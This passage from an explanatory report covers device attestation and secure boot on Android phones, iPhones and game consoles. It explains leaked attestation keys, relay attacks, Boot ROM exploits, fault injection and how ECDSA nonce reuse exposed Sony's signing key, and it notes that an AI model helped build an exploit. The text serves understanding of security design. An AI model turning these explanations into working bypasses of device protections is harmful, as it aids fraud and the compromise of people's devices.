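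| Device | It has a locked bootloader and a certified operating system from its manufacturer | About 0.4% |
| Strong | It meets the device standard and has had security updates to all parts of its system in the last year | About 14.5% |

A locked bootloader refuses to start unapproved software. Most people never unlock theirs, so the first two requirements affected few phones. The strong label affected many more, presumably including phones whose makers had stopped issuing updates. A bank that insists on the strong label turns away the owners of those phones even if they have not modified them. Google advises developers to use a range of responses instead, such as limiting what a less trusted phone can do or asking its owner for further proof of identity.

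Google acknowledges that large-scale abusers commonly obtain valid Play Integrity verdicts from real phones and supply them to bots. This is the relay problem that Parno described for TPMs. Play Integrity can report how many verdicts an app has requested on a phone in the past hour, which helps identify a phone serving many bots, but probably not one serving only a few.

### From SafetyNet to hardware-backed checks

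Google's previous service, SafetyNet Attestation, worked similarly. Software on the phone gathered evidence, and Google's servers returned a signed response. Google's sample response includes a field for the type of evaluation and two yes-or-no results, one for whether the phone matched a certified profile and one for basic integrity.

Developers had to create nonces and verify the responses on their own servers. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026), a study of how Android apps use the two services, reports that some developers did this inside the app instead, where attackers could bypass the checks.

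Google introduced Play Integrity in February 2022 and announced that June that it would retire SafetyNet. It originally planned to turn SafetyNet off from 30 June 2024, according to Google's *Discontinuing the SafetyNet Attestation API*. Google's *[Reminder] SafetyNet Attestation API support ending* (2024) gives the final date as 31 January 2025. An app that still calls the old service receives an error, according to Google's *About the SafetyNet Attestation API deprecation*.

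The move from software checks to hardware-backed signatures mattered more than the change of service. An owner with full control of Android can hide signs of tampering from software on the phone or supply false answers, but forging a signature from a key in the secure hardware is much harder.

Google introduced hardware evidence in stages. On Android 12 and earlier, Play Integrity uses it only partly, and the device label can still rely on software evidence where hardware attestation is unavailable. On Android 13 and later, every label has required hardware evidence since May 2025. Google says this requirement reduced the number of signals it must collect and evaluate for the default verdict by about 90%. The requirement also made the verdict depend much more on the secrecy of attestation keys.

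### Why many phones shared one key

A TPM uses replaceable attestation keys to prevent companies from tracking owners. Android originally used batch keys instead, each shared by a large group of phones, so an app could identify only the group a phone belonged to.

*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that Google supplied the attestation keys, each shared by a batch of phones, and required manufacturers to install one on every device with Android 8.0 or later. Sharing keys protected privacy without the phone having to contact a server after it left the factory. But someone who extracts the key from one phone can use it to sign attestations as any phone in the batch.

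A forged certificate can describe a phone with a locked bootloader, an approved operating system and a recent patch, even if the phone has none of these or does not exist. *Scrappy* (2023), which proposed a way to limit how often each device can use a service, considered this problem for attestations of a phone's serial number. Google's documentation was unclear, but the paper inferred that phones also share the key that signs these attestations. An attacker who extracted that key could invent any number of phones and get a fresh allowance for each.

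Attestation keys have leaked during manufacturing. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, written by a developer of software that verifies attestations, explains that manufacturers often stored the keys in files that the secure hardware later imported. Encryption normally ties each file to one phone, so a copy is useless elsewhere. But software for developing and testing phones may also accept unencrypted keys. If a maker or supplier uses such keys in phones for sale, anyone who obtains the file can use it on other devices. Google forbids the use of unencrypted keys in phones for sale, but automated tests cannot reliably detect it, so enforcement depends partly on makers' declarations and on audits.

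An attacker may also find a flaw in the TEE and extract a key that the factory handled correctly. The maker can fix the flaw with an update, but the attacker still has the key. The attacker can also choose which phone to attack. If a bank accepts every phone with a valid Google certificate, a key from the least secure model may be as useful as any other.

A-SIT Plus argues that leaked keys are of little use for most large-scale fraud. Criminals would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked and could not use any one key too often, and phishing is usually cheaper. The keys are more useful to someone who wants to modify their own phone and still use apps that check for modifications.

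### What happens when Google revokes a key

Google publishes a list of attestation keys that it no longer considers valid. Barnes and Willden introduced it in 2019 because the standard system for revoking certificates was not flexible enough. An entry can be permanent or temporary and may include a reason, such as a leaked key or a software flaw.

Revoking a batch key also shuts out honest owners whose phones share it, and they may not know why their phones fail the check. Google can securely give some phones a new key, and it usually delays revocation while it does so. But many older phones can't replace the key installed at the factory.

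Google says it usually revokes leaked keys within several days of discovering them, but it also considers how many people the revocation would affect. A key from a very popular phone might therefore stay valid for longer, making it more useful to a forger. Google looks for leaks in attestation data and on public websites, and receives reports from researchers. A forger who shares the key with nobody and uses it rarely is less likely to be noticed.

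Nobody appears to have published an independent count of revoked keys or measured the typical time between a leak and revocation. Anyone can count the entries on Google's public list, but one entry may cover a whole batch of phones, so this does not give the number of phones. The entries also don't record when the key leaked or when Google revoked it. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys for sale often last from days to a couple of weeks, and treats them as anecdotal. These reports may well miss keys that never went on sale, and Google's "several days" does not include the time before it discovers a leak.

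There are ways to limit the harm to honest owners. When hardware evidence is unavailable, Play Integrity can issue a temporary verdict based on other evidence. This may keep a customer's banking app working, but the bank is then relying on weaker evidence. A company that uses key attestation directly can instead record a key from the phone's hardware when the customer first registers, and later require proof that the customer is using the same phone. A key leaked from another phone does not help an attacker impersonate that customer, though it can still help someone register a modified phone.

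### Remote Key Provisioning

In 2022, Google announced a replacement for batch keys called Remote Key Provisioning. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes how it works:

1. In the factory, each phone generates its own permanent key pair. The maker reads the public key and sends it to Google, while the private key stays in the secure hardware.
2. When the phone first connects to the internet, it generates a set of attestation keys. It asks Google to certify them, signing the request with its permanent key.
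3. Google checks the signature against the public key from the factory and returns the certificates.
4. The phone gives each app a different attestation key and requests new ones when they run out or expire.

Google acts as the certificate authority, as in the TPM scheme, but it splits the work so that the server that recognises the phone does not see the attestation keys. Bires says this prevents Google from linking those keys to a particular phone. App developers cannot make that link from the keys alone, but phone owners have to trust Google to keep its records of phones and keys separate.

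The factory no longer handles private keys, so it cannot leak them. Certificates are generally valid for up to two months, which limits how long a stolen attestation key is useful, even if nobody notices the theft. An attacker who controls the permanent key could still request new certificates until Google stops issuing them. Google can revoke a single phone's key, or stop issuing certificates to phones with known software flaws until they update. A batch key would make it harder to separate an updated phone from the others.

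The change has taken longer than Google first planned. Bires wrote that Remote Key Provisioning would be mandatory from Android 13, but according to Google's current documentation, support was still optional under Android 15. Only phones that launch with Android 16 have to use it exclusively.

Google also introduced a new root key in February 2026. Phones with Remote Key Provisioning have used it exclusively since 10 April 2026. The new key uses ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, with the P-384 curve. Google plans to add another key for ML-DSA, an algorithm designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. According to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, verifiers must add the new root or they will reject most modern Android phones. They must also keep the old root, because older phones will use it indefinitely.

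A verifier that accepts both roots is still vulnerable to leaked factory keys, because a forger can pretend to have an older phone. A bank could prevent this by accepting only the new root, but it would lose every customer whose phone has a factory key. A-SIT Plus suggests that services with higher security needs might prefer or require Remote Key Provisioning. The new scheme only partly prevents a second attack, relaying through a genuine phone, which Guardsquare reported in *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (January 2026).

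### How many apps use the checks

Attestation protects a service only if the service requests it. MacDonald and Herwig examined 125,421 apps downloaded in April 2025 from a research archive at the University of Luxembourg. The set included apps with over a million downloads, samples of games and randomly chosen apps, and apps whose internal names suggested banking, cryptocurrency or government. To detect attestation, they built sample apps with each attestation service, identified text that remained after the usual methods of disguising code, and searched the downloaded apps for that text.

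About 90% of the apps referred to neither SafetyNet nor Play Integrity. The figure was 86.7% for popular apps, 89.7% for banking apps and 95.0% for games. The figure for games is surprising, since cheating gives developers an obvious reason to check the player's device.

Of the 12,847 banking apps, 1,326 referred to SafetyNet or Play Integrity. Of those, 75.8% referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had turned off about three months earlier. Only 321 apps, or 2.5% of the total, referred to Play Integrity. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the apps that referred only to SafetyNet either did not use it to protect important functions or let customers continue when the check failed. In the second case, turning off the service would have removed the protection without customers noticing.

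These figures give a small bank's app the same weight as one with ten million users, and an app may contain code that it never runs. Some apps may also lack recent updates, as more than half the government apps in the study had gone at least two and a half years without one. Popular apps had adopted the new service more often. Among those with any attestation, 69.7% referred to Play Integrity.

An app may contain Play Integrity without its developer having chosen it. MacDonald and Herwig decompiled the apps with references to the service and found its library in 7,323. In 2,393 of these, only third-party code used it. Google's own sign-in library was in over half of the apps they analysed. Such libraries often use the check to protect their provider's servers, so the app benefits only if it relies on those servers for something important.

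The study did not cover apps that verify key attestation themselves, but other research suggests that very few do. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested attestation for only 0.98% of the keys they created. A January 2021 scan found key attestation in five of 112,886 apps.

Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025) reports that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This figure does not establish how much of the difference comes from attestation, because developers who choose Play Integrity may also take more care over security in general. MacDonald and Herwig found that 94.2% of apps that called the service also used at least one other protective technique. Banking apps that called it were more likely than other banking apps to use each of the techniques studied.

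### Faults in the phones' keystores

Attestation can prove that a key is in secure hardware, but not that the hardware works properly. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 600 million devices between March and May 2024. The researchers, all at Google, added a test to Play Integrity that had the Keystore create or import keys, sign messages and encrypt data for up to one second at a time. They then analysed the results for errors and signs of weak cryptography. The test covered ordinary Keystore operations, not the attestation keys.

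The researchers found serious weaknesses in only 94 of 505 million RSA keys, or about one in 5.4 million. Eight of the weak keys came from a faulty TEE on one model of Marvell chip. The other 86 came from StrongBox on phones with Google's Tensor chips and outdated firmware, and Google had already fixed the flaw. An attestation that one of those 86 keys was in StrongBox could have been correct even though the private key could be calculated from the public one.

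Other faults were more common. Attempts to import keys failed with the same error on 41 chipsets from several manufacturers, at a median rate of 88%. Importing one type of key into StrongBox seems never to have worked on seven Google and Qualcomm chipsets. An app developer who requires hardware protection may therefore lose some customers for reasons unrelated to tampering. Moghimi and colleagues warn that such faults push developers towards less secure alternatives, including software without hardware protection.

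The researchers also found signs of timing leaks like those that had exposed private keys in TPMs. Of 131,755 devices with enough data to test, 3,159 showed a pattern that suggested their signing time depended on the secret number used in each signature, including some that used StrongBox. The test, which measured time only in milliseconds, might have missed subtler leaks and could not confirm that an attacker could recover a key.

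These results are fairly reassuring for an honest owner, because the chance of having a weak key is tiny. But a cheating owner can look for a vulnerable model and, as with TPMs, leave it without updates. Requiring recent security updates excludes some of these phones, which is one argument for the strong label.

### Who decides which systems are acceptable

The GrapheneOS project objects that Play Integrity excludes secure alternatives to the software that phone makers install. Users can lock the bootloader after installing GrapheneOS, and the phone then checks the operating system each time it starts. But Google's device label requires a certified operating system from the manufacturer, so a phone running GrapheneOS does not qualify, even if nobody has tampered with it and it has the latest security updates.

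Key attestation does not have this limitation, because the certificate identifies the key that signed the operating system. A bank could accept GrapheneOS by adding its signing keys to an approved list. GrapheneOS publishes these keys for 21 Pixel models and says it includes only devices still receiving proper security updates. It also argues that key attestation would make banks less dependent on Google's servers, since they would need to contact Google only for the list of revoked keys. In its view, apps that exclude GrapheneOS are enforcing Google's business interests rather than security.

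Google gives general reasons for its policy, though not in reply to GrapheneOS. It says that a certified device has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security and permissions model and came with Google's malware protection. It says it cannot guarantee that uncertified devices are secure or private, or that apps will work properly on them. It also points out that Play Integrity does not block anyone, that developers decide how to respond to the verdicts, and that any developer can use key attestation instead.

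Elliott and Lynch add the practical argument that Play Integrity handles differences between phones and problems with attestation keys, so developers do not have to. To accept GrapheneOS, a bank would have to maintain a list of the system's keys and update it for new phones. It would also have to decide whether to accept other independent systems, and few banks are well placed to judge their security.

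This helps explain why a bank might choose Google's service, but it does not show that the excluded systems are less secure. On Android 13 and later, a certified phone can qualify for the device label without a security update in the past year, while a fully updated phone with GrapheneOS cannot. A bank concerned mainly with known security flaws would want the opposite. Google could accept additional operating system keys without changing the phones' hardware, because the certificates already contain the necessary information.

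## Signed boot and server-approved updates on the iPhone

Apple designs the iPhone to start only operating systems that Apple has signed, so a bank does not have to decide whether to accept an iPhone running an independent operating system, as it does with Android phones. According to Apple's Platform Security guide (Apple, 2026), the phone checks signatures every time it starts, and an Apple server must approve each installation of iOS on each individual phone. Most of this is secure boot rather than remote attestation, because the phone itself enforces the result.

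### From the Boot ROM to the kernel

According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the main processor's Boot ROM contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check the signature on the bootloader, iBoot. iBoot then checks and runs the kernel. Phones with an A9 or older chip have one more bootloader between the Boot ROM and iBoot. If a bootloader fails the check, the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

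The Secure Enclave, the separate security processor inside Apple's chips, has its own start-up check. The main processor sends over a copy of the Enclave's operating system, and the Enclave's Boot ROM checks its signature. If the signature is invalid, the Enclave should stay unusable until the chip resets.

The Enclave protects the owner's data with a key unique to each chip. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, chips since the A9 have generated this key inside the Enclave, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy. Decrypting the data requires both this key and the owner's passcode. On newer phones, a separate storage chip counts each passcode guess before checking it and erases the protected data after a set number, such as ten. This should prevent the rapid guessing that became possible after researchers extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM.

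Apple also guards against some other attacks that worked on PCs. Monitoring circuits stop the Enclave if its voltage or clock leaves the safe range, which makes fault injection harder. Since the A10, some keys have depended on a hash of the Enclave's operating system, so altered software cannot obtain the same keys. The A13 added a component that computes this hash separately, in case someone finds a flaw in the Enclave's Boot ROM.

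### A new approval for each installation

A signature on software normally stays valid forever. Suppose Apple signs version 1 of an operating system, discovers a serious flaw and fixes it in version 2. Version 1 still has a genuine signature, so an owner could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, Apple requires a new approval for each installation, as Apple's *Secure software updates* explains:

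1. The phone sends Apple's server a measurement of each part of the software, a fresh nonce and its ECID, a number unique to its chip.
2. The server compares the measurements with a list of versions that Apple currently allows.
3. If they match, the server adds the ECID, signs the result and returns it.
4. The phone installs the software. Each time it starts, it checks that Apple's signature covers both its own ECID and the software it is about to run.

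In simplified form, the approval is:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *measurements* ‖ *ECID* ‖ *nonce*)

where *sk* is Apple's private key. Once Apple removes version 1 from the list, an owner who wants it back has few options.

| What the owner tries | Why it should fail |
|---|---|
| Asking Apple to approve version 1 | The server no longer signs it |
| Copying version 1 and its approval from another phone | The approval contains the other phone's ECID |
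| Reusing an approval saved from an earlier installation | The approval contains an old nonce |
| Altering version 1 to look like version 2 | The measurements do not match |

The exchange resembles remote attestation in reverse. The phone sends measurements, an identity and a nonce, but the server signs them and the phone checks the signature. Apple does not need to know whether the request is accurate, because the phone would reject an approval issued for a false ECID or measurement. The phone needs no attestation key for this exchange, so there is none for its owner to extract. The scheme depends on Apple keeping its signing key secret and on the phone performing the checks correctly.

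Apple must still supply a safe version for each model. In September 2026, it fixed a flaw that attackers may already have exploited, but only in newer versions of iOS. Owners of the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, which cannot run those versions, waited another four weeks for the fix, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*.

Apple's approval also differs from an operating licence because an iPhone needs it to install software, but not to keep running it. An owner who declines updates can keep using a flawed version after Apple stops signing it, even if the phone never contacts Apple again. The iPhone is therefore good evidence that a company can approve software separately for each device on a large scale, but it provides no evidence about devices that need permission to keep working.

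### App Attest

Apple offers remote attestation through a service called App Attest. An app creates a key pair in the Secure Enclave, and Apple certifies the public key. The company behind the app checks the certificate, the challenge it sent and the app's identity. The app can sign later requests with the same key. Each signature includes a counter that must increase, so an attacker cannot reuse an old signature.

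App Attest is meant to show that a genuine copy of the app is running on genuine Apple hardware. Unlike Android's key attestation, it does not give the app's developer a separate description of the phone's boot state and security patches. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* acknowledges the risk that one compromised device could sign for many modified copies of an app. Apple therefore provides an approximate count of the keys a device has attested over 30 days. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), a conference session for developers, recommends using this count to spot such devices and assessing the risk before blocking a customer. The count has the same weakness as Google's count of recent requests.

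### Two flaws that Apple could not patch

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the Boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. It affected hundreds of millions of devices, including every iPhone from the 4S to the X. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) called it the first public Boot ROM exploit since one for the iPhone 4 in 2010.

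An attacker needed physical access to the phone and had to connect it to a computer while the phone was starting. Restarting the phone returned it to its normal boot sequence and removed the changes, so the attacker had to repeat the process each time. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, knew of no practical fix. It also said that an attacker without the owner's PIN or fingerprint could not reach the information that the Secure Enclave protected. The iPhone 4S, 5 and 5c had no Enclave, so they lacked this protection.

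In a 2016 presentation, Apple included another Boot ROM exploit among the attacks that the Enclave should withstand, according to *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) by the security company Trail of Bits. If someone takes the chip out of its normal production mode, the Enclave changes the key that protects the owner's data, which makes the data permanently unreadable. Trail of Bits could not yet tell how much access checkm8 gave to the Enclave.

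This separation protects data from a thief. But owners who wanted to modify their own phones only had to get past the operating system's signature check, which checkm8 defeated.

Only a new chip could remove the flaw. The A12, which Apple had introduced a year earlier, was not affected, but every older chip stayed vulnerable. According to TechSpot, the flaw later provided a way to bypass the security chips in some Macs too.

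The A12 turned out to have a different flaw. In June 2026, the security company Paradigm Shift published a Boot ROM attack on the A12 and A13, the chips in the iPhone XS, XR and 11 and the second-generation SE. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attack combines a fault in a USB controller with a configuration error in Apple's permanent code. An additional defence in the A13 complicated the attack, but Paradigm Shift got past it.

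The attack again requires physical access and does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, though Paradigm Shift warned that control of the Boot ROM could allow further attacks. The A14 and later chips appear to be configured correctly, and as of November 2026 nobody seems to have published a Boot ROM flaw that affects them.

Together, the two flaws affect every iPhone from the 4S to the 11. The second became public nearly eight years after the A12 went on sale and nearly seven after the A13. Both intervals are longer than the useful life of many devices, but the iPhone 11 still receives the latest version of iOS.

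The publication date may also greatly overstate how long the chips were secure. Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police, sued Paradigm Shift in July 2026. According to 9to5Mac, Magnet claims that the attack came from confidential work by an engineer who was at the company from November 2023 to November 2024. If so, a private company was working on the attack more than 18 months before the public learned of it.

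According to *La faille boot ROM usbliter8 des puces A12 et A13 d’Apple* (Martin, 2026), the court ordered Paradigm Shift to withdraw its article and code while the case continues. The order limits access to the explanation, but the affected phones remain vulnerable.

### Fewer public jailbreaks, continuing attacks

Jailbreaking a recent iPhone usually means attacking iOS after it has started. An "untethered" jailbreak, the most convenient kind, still works after a restart. In October 2026, the security company Calif demonstrated one on an iPhone 18 Pro. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) called it the first for current Apple hardware since iOS 9, which Apple released in 2015. A public jailbreak existed for some older iPhones with iOS 26, but owners had to reactivate it after every restart, according to Menow's *Un iPhone 18 Pro sous iOS 27.0.1 conserve son jailbreak après redémarrage*.

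This decline is partly due to better security, as iTnews suggests, but demand also fell. Martin notes that Apple added many of the customisation features that people once jailbroke their phones to get. A researcher with a working exploit may also prefer to sell it or report it to Apple instead of publishing it. The shortage of public jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence of the phone's security than it would be if as many people as before were looking for exploits and publishing them.

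Attackers with other motives kept finding ways to break into iPhones. In 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found spyware from the company NSO Group using an iPhone exploit that required no action by the victim. The flaw that Apple fixed in September 2026 may have been used in what Apple called "an extremely sophisticated attack against specific targeted individuals", though Apple did not name the attacker.

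Such attacks can also reach many people. In November 2026, hackers used websites associated with 178 organisations to spread malware that exploited flaws in iPhones and iPads, according to MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit* (2026), which attributes the figure to Reuters.

Calif's demonstration also defeated Memory Integrity Enforcement, a hardware protection that Apple had introduced with the A19 chip the year before. iTnews reports that Apple fixed most of the flaws within ten days, in iOS 27.2. This is a much better outcome than for a Boot ROM flaw, but the update did not necessarily restore a phone that an attacker already controlled. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reports that in November Calif showed a jailbreak that survived an update to iOS 27.2, even with Lockdown Mode on, which disables features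 that spyware often exploits. According to The Geek's *Защита Apple не спасла*, Calif has not shown whether it could break into a phone that already had the update.

Calif has not published the full method. In general, though, a jailbreak can survive a restart without forging Apple's signature. Even if the phone starts only approved software, that software may then read a file the attacker left behind, which triggers the same bug again.

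AI may also be making exploits easier to find. Calif said that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, helped it build an attack on the same kind of memory protection in Apple's M5 chip in less than a week. Defenders benefit too, and Apple credited Anthropic with three of the 163 fixes in iOS 27.2 and OpenAI with four. A protection that held for years against human researchers may not last as long when both attackers and defenders have such tools.

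### What an exploit's price measures

The price of an exploit is a rough measure of security, even if the exploit is never published. Apple pays researchers who report flaws through its Security Bounty. Other buyers include companies that supply police and governments. A high price suggests that working exploits are scarce and that the buyer expects to gain a lot from one.

But the price also depends on secrecy. Cult of Mac points out that an exploit loses its value to these buyers once the details become public. The price then collapses, even though the phones are no more secure and more people can attack them. Apple's bounty covers only flaws in the latest operating systems and, where relevant, the latest hardware, so it is a poor guide to the security of an old phone whose Boot ROM nobody can repair.

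Buyers of remote exploits may also pay for abilities that a device's owner does not need. Spyware has to reach a stranger's phone from a distance and avoid detection, while an owner can connect cables, enter the passcode and try as often as necessary. The price could therefore greatly overstate what it would cost owners to bypass the controls on their own devices.

The price of an exploit also doesn't show its cost per device. If an exploit costs $2 million, a buyer who wants to read one person's messages pays $2 million for one phone, but a buyer who can use it on 10,000 devices pays $200 for each, plus labour. Even a very high price may therefore be a weak deterrent to someone with many devices if the exploit is a class break, meaning that it works on every device of the same type.

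## Game consoles from the first Xbox to the Switch 2

Console owners often have more to gain than iPhone owners from bypassing their device's security, because doing so can get them free games. Microsoft built secure boot into the first Xbox in 2001 to prevent this, and by 2006 Sony and Nintendo were also relying heavily on signed software.

### What console makers protect

*17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005), written by a member of a project to run Linux on the Xbox, lists three things that Microsoft wanted to prevent: people buying the console as a cheap Linux computer, running unlicensed software, and playing copied games. The first was a concern because Microsoft sold the console at a loss and made its money on games. Online play adds the aim of keeping out cheats, since a player who controls the console's software can alter the game.

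Microsoft used a single security system on the first Xbox to keep out Linux enthusiasts, amateur developers and pirates, so all three groups had the same target. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and Steil thinks this delayed the breaking of that console's security, because the Linux community didn't attack it.

The first layer of protection is secure boot, which console makers extend to games. The kernel should run a game only if it has the maker's signature. Older consoles did not do this. According to Prado's history of console security, *Breaking the console*, the first PlayStation checked that a disc was genuine but then ran whatever code was on it. Within a year of the console's launch, people had designed dozens of modification chips, or modchips. These are small circuits that owners add to the motherboard, and on the PlayStation they imitated the signal from a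 genuine disc.

The second layer protects the online service. The factory usually gives each console its own private key and a certificate for the matching public key. When the console connects, it uses the private key to prove its identity, and the network checks whether the console is on a list of banned machines. A banned owner can open a new account, but the console still has the same key. Because no other console shares that key, a ban does not shut out honest customers the way revoking an Android batch key does.

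The certificate identifies the console but not the software running on it. The network therefore needs other evidence to find modified machines, and relying on that evidence can lead to mistaken bans.

The main breaks of the older consoles, in order of launch, were:

| Console and launch | When the break became public | What failed | Could an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Xbox, late 2001 | 2002 | Secret start-up code crossed an internal bus, and its check on the next program did not work | No, Microsoft had to change a chip |
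| Xbox 360, November 2005 | Before 2011 | The console could be made to start an old kernel with a known flaw | Yes |
| Xbox 360 | 2011 | A precisely timed reset signal made the processor skip a check | No, only new hardware could |
| PlayStation 3, 2006 | December 2010 | Sony reused a secret number when signing software | Not easily |
| Switch, 2017 | 2018 | The Boot ROM had a programming error | No, only new hardware could |

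### The first Xbox's secret code

Microsoft needed start-up code that owners could not replace. The safest place for it was inside the main processor, but that would have ruled out the cheap standard Intel processors Microsoft wanted, so the company put the 512-byte code in a neighbouring chip. The processor therefore had to read the code over an internal bus every time the console started. A former Microsoft employee told Steil's group that the developers thought nobody could intercept such a fast bus.

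Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a device that captured all of the first Xbox's secret code, including the key that decrypted the next program to run.

The captured code also revealed a worse mistake. It was supposed to detect any change to the next program, but there was no room for a separate hash function, so it decrypted the program and checked only whether the last four bytes were correct. This can work if the cipher makes every byte depend on the ones before it, because an early change then corrupts the end. But Microsoft had chosen a cipher that decrypts each byte independently, so an attacker could change almost anything before the last four bytes.

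Microsoft threw away thousands of finished chips and made new ones with a different key and an added hash. The Linux project extracted the new code within two weeks after the revised consoles appeared. Its members had found a way to make the processor start from ordinary memory, which bypassed the secret code but left it readable. The new hash was unsuitable too, because changing two particular bits together left the hash the same. By then, according to Steil, Microsoft considered it too expensive to throw away the chips again.

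Owners could also take control after the console had started correctly. Several signed games did not check the length of text in their save files, so a doctored file could make the game run the owner's code. Xbox games had the same privileges as the kernel, so an error in one game exposed the entire console. The Linux project had a working attack in January 2003, told Microsoft about it and published it in July after getting no response. Nintendo's Wii, launched in 2006, had a similar weakness. Prado describes an attack on it that used an overlong name for the hero's horse in a Zelda game.

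Microsoft had little success fixing such flaws with updates. After hackers found an error in the console's main menu program, Microsoft corrected it, but owners reinstalled the old version. When Microsoft blocked that version, owners used a second signed program with the same error. Microsoft blocked that too, and they moved to a third, which came on the disc of every game with online features. Blocking this program would have stopped those games from working. Apple's separate approval for each installation is designed to prevent owners from going back to old signed software.

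### Two attacks on the Xbox 360

Microsoft wanted the Xbox 360's security system inside the processor, where nobody could read it from a bus. In a study of the Xbox 360's hardware, Copetti writes that Intel and Nvidia had been unwilling to share their designs for the first Xbox. IBM agreed to share its designs for the new console. The Xbox 360 went on sale in the United States on 22 November 2005.

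The move did not protect the console from old software. In one early attack, owners installed an outdated kernel with a known flaw, which they could start because Microsoft's protection against older versions was weak. They then exploited the flaw through a debugging connection that was briefly active during start-up. The console also trusted the software on a small controller chip without checking it. Microsoft blocked this attack with an update that stopped consoles from starting the vulnerable kernel.

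The attack that followed in 2011 used fault injection, which required cheap equipment and no error in the software. A brief reset signal at exactly the right moment during startup made the processor skip the comparison between the bootloader's hash and the approved value, so the console ran a modified bootloader. Researchers later defeated the same kind of comparison in AMD's processors. Microsoft could not correct the weakness in consoles it had already sold, but it did so in later versions of the hardware.

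### How two signatures revealed Sony's private key

In December 2010, a research group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a basic mistake when signing PlayStation 3 software. Sony used ECDSA, the signature algorithm that Google's new root key also uses. To sign a program with ECDSA, the signer chooses a secret number *k*, which must be new and unpredictable each time, and uses it to calculate a public number *r*. The rest of the signature is:

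*s* = (*h* + *r* × *sk*) ÷ *k*

Here *h* is the program's hash, treated as a number, and *sk* is the private key. The calculation uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. The usual steps of algebra still work, so multiplying both sides by *k* gives:

*s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *sk*

Anyone with a copy of the signed program knows *s*, *h* and *r*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *sk*, which is not enough to find either. A second signature adds another equation, but if the signer has chosen a new *k*, it also adds another unknown.

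Sony used the same *k* for every signature. The value of *r* depends only on *k*, so it was the same each time too, and anyone comparing two signatures could see the repetition. Two programs with different hashes then give:

*s*₁ × *k* = *h*₁ + *r* × *sk*

*s*₂ × *k* = *h*₂ + *r* × *sk*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the private key:

(*s*₁ − *s*₂) × *k* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) ÷ (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

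Putting *k* back into the first equation gives the private key:

*sk* = (*s*₁ × *k* − *h*₁) ÷ *r*

Small numbers and ordinary arithmetic are enough to show how this works. Suppose that *r* is 3. The first program has a hash of 11 and a signature value of 7, and the second has a hash of 26 and a signature value of 10. The equations are:

7*k* = 11 + 3*sk*

10*k* = 26 + 3*sk*

The difference between the two equations is 3*k* = 15, so *k* is 5. The first equation then becomes 35 = 11 + 3*sk*, so the private key, *sk*, is 8.

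The timing attacks on TPMs needed more than a thousand signatures because timing revealed only a little about each secret number. With the PlayStation 3, any two signatures were enough, and nobody had to measure or open a console to get them.

This was Sony's own signing key, so it also mattered more than a TPM's key, which lets an attacker impersonate one device. Anyone who had Sony's key could sign software that PlayStation 3 consoles would accept as Sony's. The hacker George Hotz published it, and Sony sued him and later settled. Prado explains that Sony could not easily revoke the key because it was part of the console's root of trust. Rejecting every signature made with the key would also have blocked legitimate software that Sony had signed.

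### Breaks that owners must repeat on each console

Once Sony's key was public, using it on another PlayStation 3 took little more than a download. The Xbox 360 reset attack needed extra hardware in every console. If a bypass costs *D* to discover and *c* to apply to each machine, then using it on *N* machines costs:

*D* + *N* × *c*

Publishing an attack removes most of *D* for everyone who comes later, but *c* remains. Suppose a modchip and its installation cost $50. Modifying 10,000 consoles then costs $500,000, and someone has to open each one. With a leaked signing key, each additional console costs almost nothing.

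A modification that initially takes a specialist several hours may become a simple job once there are enough customers. The first Xbox modchips needed 31 soldered wires. Hackers then discovered that the console would start from a different connection that Microsoft used in its factories, which needed only nine. Some later chips had spring-loaded pins instead of soldered wires, so owners could fit them within minutes. Microsoft removed some of the contacts from later consoles, but Steil found that this only made installation a little harder.

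The Nintendo Switch had both kinds of break. It went on sale in 2017 with an Nvidia Tegra X1 chip. In 2018, the researcher Kate Temkin and her team disclosed an error in the chip's Boot ROM. The code that received data over USB in recovery mode did not properly limit how much it accepted, so an owner could send too much and take control before the console had checked any signature. The attack required only a piece of wire and a USB connection to a computer or small adapter.

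Nintendo could correct the error only in new hardware, which left millions of consoles vulnerable. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026) reports that the first consoles from 2017 and some from 2018 can be hacked without a modchip. A modchip is needed for consoles that Nintendo corrected at the factory and for later models such as the Switch Lite and the OLED version. The new hardware therefore prevented a class break only on consoles not yet sold, each of which had to be modified individually.

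### The PlayStation 4 and 5 in late 2026

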